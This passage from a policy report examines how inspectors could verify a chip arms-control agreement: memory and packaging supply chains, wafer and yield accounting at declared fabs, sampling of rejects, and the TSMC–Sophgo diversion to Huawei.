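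Domestic production would remove even this advantage. China's output of dichlorosilane rose from 18,559 kg in 2022 to 140,221 kg in 2024, and Japan's share of the Chinese market fell from 80% to 60% by the first half of 2025. Resist is harder to make, but Chen (2026) reports in *China's chip material makers riding the AI boom close in on Japan* that Chinese suppliers are investing heavily in many kinds of advanced materials. If they succeed, inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well as Japanese records.

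### What reporting rules could add

Governments already collect some of the necessary information. China requires exporters of germanium, a metal used in optical chips, to name the customer and the intended use. According to Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication*, this lets Chinese officials see much of the supply chain beyond their borders. Japan's resist licences presumably produce similar records, though a licence application records only what the buyer claims.

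Nuclear safeguards include a way to check such claims. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger form of safeguards agreement, states report exports of listed nuclear equipment to the IAEA every quarter, and the agency can then ask the importing state to confirm what arrived. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* outlines a similar system for chips, in which upstream suppliers account for chipmaking machines and inspectors monitor procurement, perhaps with cameras at the most centralised suppliers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that firms document every transfer and storage of components along the supply chain. For resist, this would mean tracking each batch past the distributor to the fab that used it.

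Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their production and trade in listed chemicals, but exporters' and importers' figures often disagree, partly because countries classify and round their trade data differently. The convention's thresholds are also far too high for detecting a hidden fab. A plant making one of the convention's most widely traded groups of chemicals has to declare it only above 30 tonnes a year, while the hidden fab would use about a quarter of a tonne of dichlorosilane. A chip agreement would need thresholds in kilograms or litres. Thresholds that low are practical for resist and EUV mask blanks, but would create too much paperwork for inspectors if they covered common gases.

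The lists would also need regular updates. Members of the chemical weapons treaty added the Novichok nerve agents to their lists only in 2019, the year after someone used one in Salisbury, England. Chip materials change faster. Fujifilm has begun sending customers samples of a fluorine-free immersion resist, and other suppliers are developing their own, according to TechInsights' *Beyond the Resist*. A rule that defined immersion resist by its current ingredients could soon miss some products, so the drafters should define it by the wavelength of light it responds to.

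## Memory and packaging as checkpoints

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is much better evidence than gas or photoresist, because a hidden fab's accelerators would use a large share of the supply. The example fab's accelerators would need 2.5 million HBM stacks a year, and Patel and colleagues expected CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory (DRAM), to produce only about 2 million in 2026. Inspectors who count memory can therefore set an upper bound on how many accelerators a state could have finished, even if they do not know where it makes the processors. Old stockpiles and accelerators that use other kinds of memory loosen this bound.

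### Why the processor needs fast memory

A language model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are too many to fit on the processor die. To generate each token (a word or part of one), the processor has to read the parameters from memory again. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 GB at 4 bits per parameter, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США. Huawei выпустила новый ИИ-чип* (2026). Huawei's newest accelerator, the Ascend 950DT, can read 4 TB a second, so it could generate at most 114 tokens a second with this model. The cheaper 950PR has the same processor die, as Epoch AI notes, but it reads only 1.6 TB a second and could generate at most 46 tokens a second.

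Serving many users at once helps because each reading of the parameters can serve all of them. The Ascend 950 die performs up to 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, and each parameter needs about two operations per token. To keep the die busy, the 950DT has to process about 125 tokens each time it reads the parameters, and the 950PR about 310. Training on large batches of text and reading long prompts easily exceed both numbers, but generating answers often does not.

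Slow memory can still hold back training, because developers now train models partly on answers the models generate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, calculates that faster memory lets Nvidia's H20 generate answers 20% faster than the H100, even though the H20 has reduced computing power for the Chinese market.

### How manufacturers stack HBM and attach it

HBM is fast because it has many data connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation in most accelerators today, has 1,024 connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, or about 1.2 TB a second in total. A package of the fastest phone memory carries slightly more per connection but has only 64 connections, so it delivers 85 GB a second.

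The DRAM dies in a stack start on ordinary memory wafers. An etching machine cuts narrow holes into the silicon, and a plating machine fills them with copper to make vertical wires called through-silicon vias (TSVs). Each die can have about 3,000 TSVs, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*. Grinders then thin the wafer until the vias reach the other side. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve dies and joins them with tiny solder bumps, on top of a base die that handles communication with the processor. A stack of current dies holds 24 or 36 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

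One bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If all losses came from stacking, a yield of 70% on an eight-die stack would mean that 96% of layers succeeded. If 84% of layers succeeded, the yield would be 25%.

Hybrid bonding replaces the solder bumps with direct contact between copper pads, which allows more connections in the same area. The surfaces must be extremely flat and well aligned. SK Hynix does not expect to need hybrid bonding for large-scale production until one of the next generations, HBM4E or HBM5, according to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026).

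A packaging plant attaches the memory to the processor by placing both on an interposer, a slice of wired silicon. It then mounts the interposer on a larger base, seals the package and tests it. Nvidia's Blackwell has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks in one package.

| Step | Specialised tools | Some of the main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Making vias | Deep silicon etchers, copper platers | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron |
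| Thinning wafers | Grinders, temporary bonders | Disco, EV Group |
| Stacking with solder bumps | Thermal compression bonders | Hanmi, ASMPT |
| Hybrid bonding | Wafer and die bonders | EV Group, Besi |
| Printing interposers | Older lithography machines | Canon, Nikon |
| Attaching dies to the interposer | High-accuracy die bonders | Besi, ASMPT |
| Final test | Memory and processor testers | Advantest, Teradyne |

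### From stacks to accelerators

Every finished accelerator with HBM contains a known number of stacks, so

accelerators ≤ (stacks made + stacks imported + old stock) / stacks per accelerator

Huawei has not said how many stacks the 950DT contains, but its 144 GB of memory would fit in four 36 GB stacks or six 24 GB stacks. If inspectors counted 2 million stacks in a year, Huawei could have finished at most 500,000 accelerators with four stacks each, or 333,000 with six. Counting gigabytes would be better, because the maximum would then not depend on the height of the stacks.

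Inspectors can also work backwards from the number of chips to the memory they require. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, has announced that it will install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to the Korean news site OhmyNews. Those chips will need 23 million GB of memory, or 640,000 of the taller stacks. If a state's declared memory plants had made fewer stacks than that and it had no imports or stock, inspectors would know that some memory was missing from the accounts.

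A cheater can loosen the limit by putting less memory in each accelerator. With four stacks instead of eight, the same memory would supply twice as many accelerators, each with half the bandwidth.

The limit is most useful against a state that tries to make everything in secret. At eight stacks per accelerator, the hidden fab's processors would need about 208,000 stacks a month. If an HBM die measures about 120 mm², a wafer holds about 530 dies, enough for 66 eight-die stacks. At a yield of 25%, the cheater would need to start about 12,600 memory wafers a month, nearly six times the 2,200 it needs for processors. Even at 70%, it would need 4,500. A secret memory fab would be easier to find than the secret processor fab, so a cheater would prefer to use an old stockpile or divert memory from a declared plant.

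### Supply in late 2026

Micron had 18% of the HBM market in the second quarter, and SK Hynix and Samsung had nearly all the rest. Samsung is selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, but all three companies have more orders than they can fill. SK Hynix has said some customers are asking for shorter stacks so that the same number of memory dies makes more stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

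CXMT is at least a generation behind. In October, it planned to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its stacks worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. These figures come from two unnamed people cited in *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters report published by The Standard. One of them said the stacks performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. DonanımHaber relayed a separate September report that put the yield of CXMT's HBM3 at 25% to 30%.

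CXMT is also building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM, with a capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a stack, the plant could supply HBM for only 90,000 950DTs a year. If it is a wafer, which seems more likely for a plant costing at least $2.5 billion, it could supply enough for about a million at a 25% yield. A declaration that did not define its units would therefore be almost useless.

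The origin of Huawei's own HBM is a bigger problem. Huawei designed two types, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, but has not said who makes them or where. The 950PR has been on sale since early 2026, so somebody has been supplying the memory. Tom's Hardware found no Chinese manufacturer that could yet produce HBM in volume. The supplier could be a Chinese plant that outsiders have underestimated, or Huawei could be using foreign dies in packages of its own design. A teardown might settle this, as one did for the older 910C. Investigators found memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in that chip, according to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*.

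In February 2027 Huawei will present another design at a conference in San Francisco. It joins five layers by hybrid bonding and has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4. The paper's title specifies "wafer-on-wafer" bonding, in which the manufacturer joins whole wafers before cutting them into dies and so cannot discard bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, only 59% of the five-layer stacks would, even with perfect bonding. Huawei has not published the yield or named a manufacturer, and it is not publicly known whether the design is for an Ascend chip.

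### Stocks from before the controls

The United States restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. The plans had leaked almost six months earlier, according to IFP, and Huawei used the time to buy more than a year's supply. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in total, including some that arrived after the controls. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of these, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline for full compliance.

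Thirteen million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, which have eight each. Patel and colleagues also estimate that Huawei made 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly the smaller 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If a 910B has four stacks, Huawei would have used about 7.9 million stacks in the two years and should have roughly 5 million left.

That leaves about 5 million stacks, roughly what the hidden fab would need for two years of production. Nothing suggests that a hidden fab has them. Other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon, also use HBM, and packaging plants ruin some stacks. But an inspectorate that began work today would still have to establish where the stacks went, because memory keeps for years in dry storage. 世界新聞網's *華為研發新HBM晶片 標榜性能超越韓廠* relays a Bloomberg report that China's stock of foreign HBM is dwindling, but gives no number.

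### Did memory limit Huawei?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of that year. CXMT's 2 million stacks would then be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, so Huawei's output would fall even though SMIC could make processor dies for millions of them. They pointed out that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax its controls on HBM but not on lithography machines.

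They were right that memory would be scarce. By September 2026, Huawei had raised the quoted price of a 950DT card by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and Cambricon and others had raised their prices too. Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that Reuters' sources blamed the cost of HBM. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000 there, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Four units at that price would make up over 40% of the price of a 950DT. But HBM is short everywhere, so the export controls did not cause the whole increase.

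The forecast for CXMT was probably too optimistic. Its limited production of HBM3E starts at the end of 2026, so it is unlikely to have made 2 million stacks during the year unless it made many more of the older types than anyone has reported.

The forecast for Huawei is harder to check, because nobody appears to have published a reliable count of its 2026 output. Huawei was aiming for about 600,000 910Cs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Particle News' *teardowns find tsmc and samsung parts in huawei ai chips*. That would take 4.8 million stacks, so Huawei must have expected far more memory than CXMT alone could provide. Feith cites an estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or roughly 190,000 to 500,000 910Cs. That range is consistent with the forecast, but it may be based on similar assumptions about memory.

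The weakest part of Patel and colleagues' forecast was the assumption that no smuggled memory would arrive. Stan reports that Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. The 960DT is due in early 2027 with 288 GB of memory, according to unwire.hk's *華為自研 HBM 登 ISSCC 2027 昇騰 960DT 標稱頻寬高於 B300* (2026). Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules, and The Information could not establish how much HBM reaches China this way.

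Memory therefore appears to have held Huawei back, but outsiders could not have used it to calculate Huawei's output. They did not know how much memory was in stock or being imported, or who manufactured Huawei's own HBM. An inspectorate would need all three facts to set a useful limit on its estimate of output.

### Packaging plants

Advanced packaging is a chokepoint for Nvidia because TSMC controls it, but it is not one for China. Patel and colleagues expected Chinese packaging plants to have lower yields than TSMC's but still identified memory as the bottleneck. Two Chinese packaging companies, JCET and Tongfu, are also developing the via and stacking steps for HBM.

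The hidden fab's packaging line would be small. It would have to assemble about 26,000 accelerators a month, each with two processor dies and eight memory stacks, which means placing 260,000 parts a month on interposers. A bonder that placed 100 parts an hour and ran 80% of the time could place 58,000 a month, so five would be enough. If each accelerator needed 2,400 mm² of interposer, a wafer would provide about 15, and the line would use some 1,700 interposer wafers a month. Many legacy fabs could print the wires on an interposer, because they are around 20 times as wide as the finest wires in a 7 nm chip.

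Ordinary packaging plants already have wafer saws, bonders, moulding machines and testers. An operator converting one to package AI chips would mainly have to add more accurate bonders, grinders for very thin wafers and X-ray inspection machines, and learn to keep a large package from warping as it heats up. Poor yields would be expensive, because a failed package can waste eight good HBM stacks. Satellite images would not show the conversion, because the plant would not need a much larger building or an unusual power supply.

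Stacking the memory also requires thermal compression bonders. At eight dies per stack and a 25% yield, the line would make about 6.7 million bonds a month, so the operator would need 23 bonders if each managed 500 bonds an hour. Inspectors could register these machines, but the operator would not necessarily need advanced ones. The United States restricts sales of Hanmi's advanced bonders, and Patel and colleagues think older ones running more slowly would work without adding much cost.

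### Converting ordinary memory plants

A DRAM fab uses mostly the same machines whether it makes laptop memory or HBM. CXMT operates three DRAM fabs, each with a capacity of about 100,000 wafers a month. The hidden fab's 12,600 memory wafers would be about 4% of their combined monthly capacity, or 2% if CXMT reaches the 600,000 wafers a month that its expansion plans imply.

Patel and colleagues calculate that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half of CXMT's wafers, once it had the extra tools for vias and stacking. OhmyNews reports that CXMT planned to convert 20% of its DRAM capacity to HBM in 2026. At today's capacity and a 25% yield, that share would produce about 12 million stacks a year. The company has evidently made far fewer, which shows that the later steps are limiting its output. It can still buy advanced via-making equipment from Japanese suppliers,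 so this bottleneck may not last.

Wafer-on-wafer bonding would open another route. YMTC, China's main maker of flash memory, already mass-produces bonded pairs of wafers at two fabs that together start about 200,000 wafers a month. Its technology is good enough that Samsung licensed the patents in 2025. If Huawei's five-layer design works, some of the equipment and skills for making it would be in a flash memory plant, where an inspector looking for conventional HBM might not think to check. The wafer maker XMC, which YMTC controlled until July, has also been building a small HBM line in Wuhan since 2024, although nobody has confirmed any production.

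### Accelerators without HBM

A cheater could avoid the HBM count by using ordinary memory. The table shows how much this would slow the 70-billion-parameter model for one user. The last column is an upper limit that real systems would not reach.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in the Ascend 950DT | 4 TB/s | 114 |
| GDDR7, as in Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 | 1.8 TB/s | 51 |
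| Cheaper HBM in the Ascend 950PR | 1.6 TB/s | 46 |
| Sixteen packages of LPDDR5X phone memory | 1.4 TB/s | 39 |
| Four packages of LPDDR5X | 0.34 TB/s | 10 |

GDDR, the memory on graphics cards, does surprisingly well here, but CXMT does not list any among its products. CXMT does make LPDDR5X in large quantities for phones, so inspectors would learn nothing from a purchase of it. According to CNews, Huawei's Atlas 350 card, which uses the 950PR, has a bandwidth of only 1.4 TB a second. Sixteen packages of phone memory could therefore match the bandwidth of a card that Huawei sells today.

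A cheater with this slower memory would need almost three times as many processors to generate as many tokens as with 950DTs. The hidden fab would then have to grow from 2,200 to about 6,300 wafers a month, unless software could reduce the data each token requires. The fab might hardly have to grow for training on large batches of text, which depends more on computing speed. Patel and colleagues consider GDDR and LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models because modern training and large-scale use both involve so much generation, though they are judging commercial use rather than a secret state project.

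Some designs place the memory on the processor. PieceMakers, a memory designer, is working on DRAM bonded directly to the processor, and the Chinese firm DFSX is developing three-dimensional DRAM to get around the HBM shortage, according to Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*. The American company Groq built a chip that keeps its data in SRAM, a very fast memory made in the same process as the processor. The first version holds only 230 MB, so the 35 GB model would need more than 150 chips. A cheater using this design would need no separate memory but would have to make many more processor dies.

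### What inspectors would count, and where

The best place to start is the base die, because every conventional stack has exactly one, whatever its height. Inspectors could count the base dies arriving at the stacking plant and compare that count with the number of finished and failed stacks. At the DRAM fabs, they would count only the wafers that went on to have vias made, and could ignore the much larger number made for phones and computers. At flash memory plants with wafer bonders, they would check what the bonded wafers were for.

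Each party would declare its stock of unused HBM when the agreement began, and inspectors would count and seal it. They could check the declarations against past shipment records from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. The count should include HBM already attached to a processor. American export rules have treated such packages differently from memory sold alone, a gap that IFP asked the government to close in 2025. The count should also include scrapped accelerators, since somebody could reuse their memory.

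At accelerator packaging plants, inspectors would compare the processor dies and HBM stacks going in with the accelerators, rejects and leftovers coming out. The HBM standards give each stack an electronic serial number that a tester can read. Inspectors could therefore pick an accelerator in a data center and check which plant had declared its memory, although they would need to guard against copied numbers.

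Low yields would make these accounts hard to trust. Suppose CXMT had a true yield of 30% and declared 20%. It could then divert one in three of its good stacks, and its wafer and base-die counts would still look correct. Inspectors would have to test a random sample of the declared rejects and watch the plant crush the rest.

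## Undeclared production inside declared fabs

A declared processor fab can under-report its yield just as a memory plant can. Suppose a fab starts 45,000 wafers a month, all for Ascend dies. That is Patel and colleagues' estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025. If the fab understated its yield by two percentage points, it could set aside chips with more total computing power than those made by the hidden fab of 2,200 wafers a month. It would need no secret building or extra lithography machines. Inspectors would have to find the discrepancy in the fab's records or scrap.

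### The records a wafer leaves

Blank wafers arrive in sealed boxes. Each wafer has its own number, usually laser-engraved near the edge. The fab loads the wafers in batches of up to 25 into closed pods, which travel on overhead tracks. A central program, the manufacturing execution system, selects the next machine for each pod and records a wafer start when a pod enters the line.

A wafer then spends roughly three months in the fab. An advanced chip goes through more than 1,000 steps, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Process*, a guide from Averroes, which sells inspection software. At each step, the machine logs the wafer or its pod, the time and the settings. A lithography machine also logs which mask it used. Inspection machines photograph some wafers along the way to look for defects.

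Once the wiring is complete, a tester touches each die with fine needles to check whether it works. It stores the results in a wafer map, a grid that marks the good and bad dies. A packaging plant, often owned by another company, uses the map to decide which dies to keep after a saw cuts the wafer. The rest become scrap, and the good ones leave with shipping papers.

| Record | Could the fab falsify it alone? | What it has to agree with |
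|---|---|---|
| Wafer start | Yes, in its own database | Deliveries of blank wafers, machine logs |
| Mask use | Only by changing the lithography logs too | The mask shop's deliveries |
| Machine logs | With difficulty, because hundreds of machines keep them | Each other, and service engineers' readings |
| Inspection images | With difficulty | Machine logs, wafer maps |
| Electrical test | Yes, by changing the pass limits | Inspection images, yields of other products |
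| Dicing | Only if it cuts its own wafers | The packaging plant's receipts |
| Scrap | Yes, if nobody watches the destruction | Wafer maps, the weight of the scrap |
| Shipment | Only with the customer's help | The customer's receipts, customs papers |

To hide a pod of 25 wafers completely, a manager would have to remove about 1,000 visits from the logs of many machines. Some of those machines also count wafers to schedule maintenance. It would be easier to leave the records in place and call the pod a test batch, because fabs run many wafers only to check their machines. Inspectors should therefore count test wafers too, and see them again when the fab recycles or scraps them.

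Underreporting yield takes much less work. The manager changes the pass limits in the test program so that working dies appear on the wafer map as rejects. All records from before the test remain accurate, and he then only has to get the working dies out of the scrap.

A government could order a domestic mask shop, packaging plant and customer to falsify their records as well. Matching records are therefore more convincing when some of them belong to companies in other countries.

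### Counting wafers and counting good dies

Inspectors can check a plant's accounts with one equation:

missing = opening stock + input − output − closing stock

Suppose the fab begins the month with 135,000 wafers in process, about three months' worth. It starts 45,000 more, ships 44,000 and hands over 800 as scrap. Inspectors should then find 135,200 wafers at the end of the month. If they find 135,100, the missing 100 wafers could carry 3,200 good Ascend dies at a 40% yield, equivalent to about 1,300 H100s.

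Wafers can be counted exactly because they are separate, numbered objects. At 25 to a pod, 135,200 wafers would fill about 5,400 pods, which the track system can locate. Inspectors can account for a broken wafer by weighing the pieces, since a whole 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams.

Nuclear inspectors often have a harder job, because some plants handle plutonium as a liquid or powder, and operators have to estimate how much is in the pipes and waste. In 2003 Japan said its Tokai reprocessing plant could not account for 206 kg of plutonium, about 3% of what the plant had handled over 25 years. Later calculations reduced the gap to 59 kg.

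Inspectors can also count dies exactly, because the masks fix how many there are on each wafer. But working and defective dies look the same, so inspectors have to rely on the fab's own test results to know how many work.

At 80 dies per wafer, a declared fab that processes 45,000 wafers a month makes 3.6 million dies. If 40% work, it has 1,440,000 good dies. If it reports a 38% yield, it declares 1,368,000 and leaves 72,000 unaccounted for. At 0.4 H100-equivalents (H100e) each, those dies provide about 29,000 H100e a month, while the hidden fab would make about 21,000. By underreporting its yield by two percentage points, the declared fab could accumulate 500,000 H100e in about 17 months.

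However, SMIC does not devote all its advanced capacity to Ascend dies. If it devoted a tenth, understating the yield by two percentage points would hide only about 2,900 H100e a month. To match the hidden fab's output, the manager would have to report a yield of about 25% when the true yield was 40%.

The example also uses a 2025 die. Huawei's chip for this year, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² instead of two of 665 mm², according to Epoch AI. About 143 of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and each is equivalent to about a quarter of an H100. With a two-point lie, a fab making only these dies would hide about 129,000 of them a month, or 33,000 H100e, so the smaller die hardly changes the result.

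### What counts as a working die

How "yield" is defined can change the reported figure by more than a two-point lie would. In early 2025, the Washington think tank CSIS reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that about 20% of SMIC's Ascend dies were fully functional. The Financial Times had just reported about 40%. CSIS's sources rejected the higher figure, and CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have included dies that worked with degraded performance.

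Chipmakers commonly sell such dies. The encyclopedia article *Semiconductor device fabrication* says they sort chips by how many parts work and put the weaker ones in cheaper products. CSIS says Huawei's customers have little demand for degraded chips, but a cheating government might still want them. If 20% of the dies in the example were degraded and each performed half as well as a good one, they would add 144,000 H100e a month. An agreement should count every die that can compute, because one that counted only fully functional dies would miss this output even if every declaration were true.

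Inspectors could also compare yields across products, because the same defect density applies to all of them. By the random-defect formula given earlier, a 20% yield on the Ascend die implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. A phone chip of 137 mm², the size Epoch AI gives for Huawei's Kirin 9020, should then yield about 72%. If the Ascend yield is 40%, the phone chip should yield about 83%. CSIS puts SMIC's phone-chip yield at 50% to 70%, which fits the lower Ascend figure better, although the two estimates may come from the same people.

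This comparison would expose a manager who reported half the true yield on one product, but not the two-point lie, which changes the expected phone-chip yield by less than one point.

### Testing samples and destroying scrap

An inspectorate could estimate the yield itself by testing dies that it picked at random. With a sample of n dies and a true yield Y, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(Y(1 − Y)/n)

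At a 40% yield, testing 1,000 dies gives a margin of error of three percentage points, too wide to distinguish 38% from 40%. Testing about 9,200 dies would narrow it to one point. Inspectors would have to take them from many wafers, because dies on the same wafer tend to fail together.

Testing the rejects is more efficient. In the example, the fab declares about 2.2 million rejects a month, but 72,000 of them, or 3.2%, work. If inspectors tested 71 rejects at random, they would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. An honest fab also rejects a few working dies by mistake, so a single working reject would prove little. But if one in 200 of an honest fab's rejects worked, a sample of 1,000 should contain about five working dies, compared with 32 in the same size sample from the dishonest fab.

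A careful cheater would remove the good dies from the reject pile before the inspectors arrived and replace the 72,000 missing dies with something else, such as blank pieces of silicon or rejects from an earlier month. Inspectors therefore have to count the rejects, check that they are genuine, and watch the plant crush them so that they cannot be presented again.

If a sample of n rejects contains no working dies and no fakes, inspectors can be 95% confident that working dies and fakes together make up less than about 3/n of the whole pile. The table shows how many dies could still go missing each month.

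| Monthly check | Dies that could still be missing | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Test 1,000 dies of all kinds | 109,000 | 44,000 |
| Test 9,200 dies of all kinds | 36,000 | 14,400 |
| Count and destroy all rejects, after testing 1,000 | 6,700 | 2,700 |
| Count and destroy all rejects, after testing 10,000 | 670 | 270 |

The last check reduces the gap from 29,000 H100e to fewer than 300. That still exceeds the MIRI draft's limit of 16, but at that rate a cheater would need more than 150 years to accumulate 500,000 H100e.

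Inspectors should test the dies before anyone cuts the wafers, while every die is still in a known position. They would need their own tester and test program, because the fab could supply a program that failed good dies. They could catch a doctored program by including some dies they already knew worked. If each test took three minutes, one tester could complete 10,000 tests in 500 hours, which is less than a month.

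The same checks would also be needed once the wafers reach the packaging plant, where CSIS's industry sources said about a quarter of Ascend 910Cs failed. A diverted die would also need memory, so records of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) provide a separate check.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

In the best-documented diversion from an advanced fab, the chip designer Sophgo ordered a large number of AI dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 and passed off Huawei's design as its own, according to TechSpot. The diversion involved no false production figures. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when American export controls cut the company off.

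In autumn 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC stopped shipping to its customer Sophgo. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei, but the US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. In November 2024, the Commerce Department also ordered TSMC to stop sending China advanced chips that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters article.

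Published counts of the dies differ. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters the count was nearly 3 million, and Patel and colleagues say more than 2.9 million. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote only of "millions" in a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

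These figures are consistent, because "more than 2 million" is a minimum. As a rough check, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo. At a plausible price of $10,000 a wafer, that is 50,000 wafers with 4 million dies. TSMC's 7 nm process reportedly has about 0.07 defects per square centimetre, which gives a yield of 63% on a die this size, or 2.5 million good dies. A slightly lower price or a few more usable dies per wafer would bring the total to 2.9 million. The higher figure is therefore credible, though Heim and Patel may have relied on some of the same information.

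Estimates are harder to compare when they count finished accelerators, because an Ascend 910B contains one die and a 910C contains two. SemiAnalysis converts the 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. CSIS converts its 2 million dies into 1 million 910Cs. These conversions are upper limits because packaging ruins some dies.

Sources also disagree about which die TSMC made. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* argues that it was the original Ascend 910 die from 2019, and that the 910B and 910C "have nothing to do with TSMC". Notebookcheck reports that a later teardown found TSMC dies in a 910C, so the second claim is probably wrong.

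An inspector who checked TSMC's wafer accounts in 2024 would have found nothing missing, because TSMC had recorded the wafers and shipped them to the customer who ordered them. Only the customer's account of the design and its final user was false. TechSpot thinks TSMC could not have known that the dies were for Huawei, but notes that a small company had ordered a complex and expensive AI chip. Heim argues that TSMC should have refused the order because the design was for AI and the customer was in China.

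TSMC might have discovered the deception from the masks before production began. It had manufactured the original Ascend 910 for Huawei until 2020, so it presumably still had the layout. If Sophgo's order was for the same die, comparing the masks with the old files would have shown a match. If it was for a redesigned 910B, the two layouts might still have shared recognisable blocks. Production had gone on for at least nine months before the teardown.

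American regulators could fine TSMC up to twice the value of the illegal sales, which would be about $1 billion on Epoch AI's estimate. They do not appear to have imposed any penalty.

The US government has instead changed what it expects of chipmakers. A rule from January 2025 required them to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled AI chip unless it met an exemption, but a Trump administration announcement that May left the rule's status unclear. A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), it applies the presumption to logic chips made at 16 or 14 nm and below that meet certain transistor-count criteria, unless an approved designer vouches for them. Most designers with Chinese parent companies can no longer overcome the presumption.

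An arms-control agreement could use the same presumption, requiring customers to show that a chip is not for AI. This would cause some disruption. TSMC has reportedly held back several shipments while it checks them, and the existing rule also affects phone, television and car chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Samsung has halted some shipments too, according to a Financial Times report cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

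### SMIC's wafer bridge

Patel and colleagues reported that a bridge joins SMIC's blacklisted fab to a legacy fab that can still import many advanced machines. They suspect that SMIC sends wafers across the bridge to use those machines for advanced chips.

The suspicion is reasonable, but they have published no records of wafers crossing the bridge, and the claim seems to rest on their analysis alone. SMIC might instead use the bridge mostly for legacy wafers, or to balance the load between similar machines.

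SMIC might not need a bridge, because it can move the machines instead. Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later install them in any fab. CSIS's sources describe such a case. Two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American equipment after telling the sellers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. SMIC then acquired unused machines from them and from Huawei's fab in Dongguan, in a deal negotiated in late 2024 and completed in early 2025. The machines went to SN2, SMIC's 7 nm plant in Shanghai.

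CSIS could not establish where all of SMIC's 7 nm production would take place. SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers per month by the end of 2025, more than the roughly 42,500 that CSIS had expected the SN2 fab to handle. SMIC might have fitted the extra production into SN2 or begun using SN1, its 14 nm fab.

A bridge between two fab buildings can hide AI chip production from inspectors who check each building separately. Suppose the legacy fab starts 500 wafers for AI chips but declares them as 28 nm products. The wafers cross the bridge for their finest layers, return for the rest of their wiring, and leave the fab declared as 28 nm chips. Both buildings' wafer counts would balance, and neither building would have recorded a wafer start for an AI chip.

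Nuclear inspectors divide a site into material balance areas and measure whatever crosses from one to another. For SMIC, the simplest solution would be to treat the two connected buildings as one area and apply the stricter rules to both. If SMIC objected, inspectors could put a reader on the bridge to record each pod's number and direction. They could then ask why a wafer declared as 28 nm had crossed, and test dies from it. They would also need a register of the machines in each building, since the bridge reader would not record anything that arrived by lorry.

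### Monitoring that protects trade secrets

Fabs keep their yields, machine settings and customers' designs secret. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral verification bodies and privacy-preserving data sharing. It finds that no single technique is enough and recommends stricter checks for more critical chips. The paper is mainly about detecting tampering with chips, but inspectors counting chips would face the same secrecy.

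Inspectors need cameras at the doors where blank wafers arrive, the exits where finished wafers leave, and the scrap crusher, but not at the production machines. The images could stay on site in a sealed recorder, which inspectors would open only if the wafer accounts did not balance.

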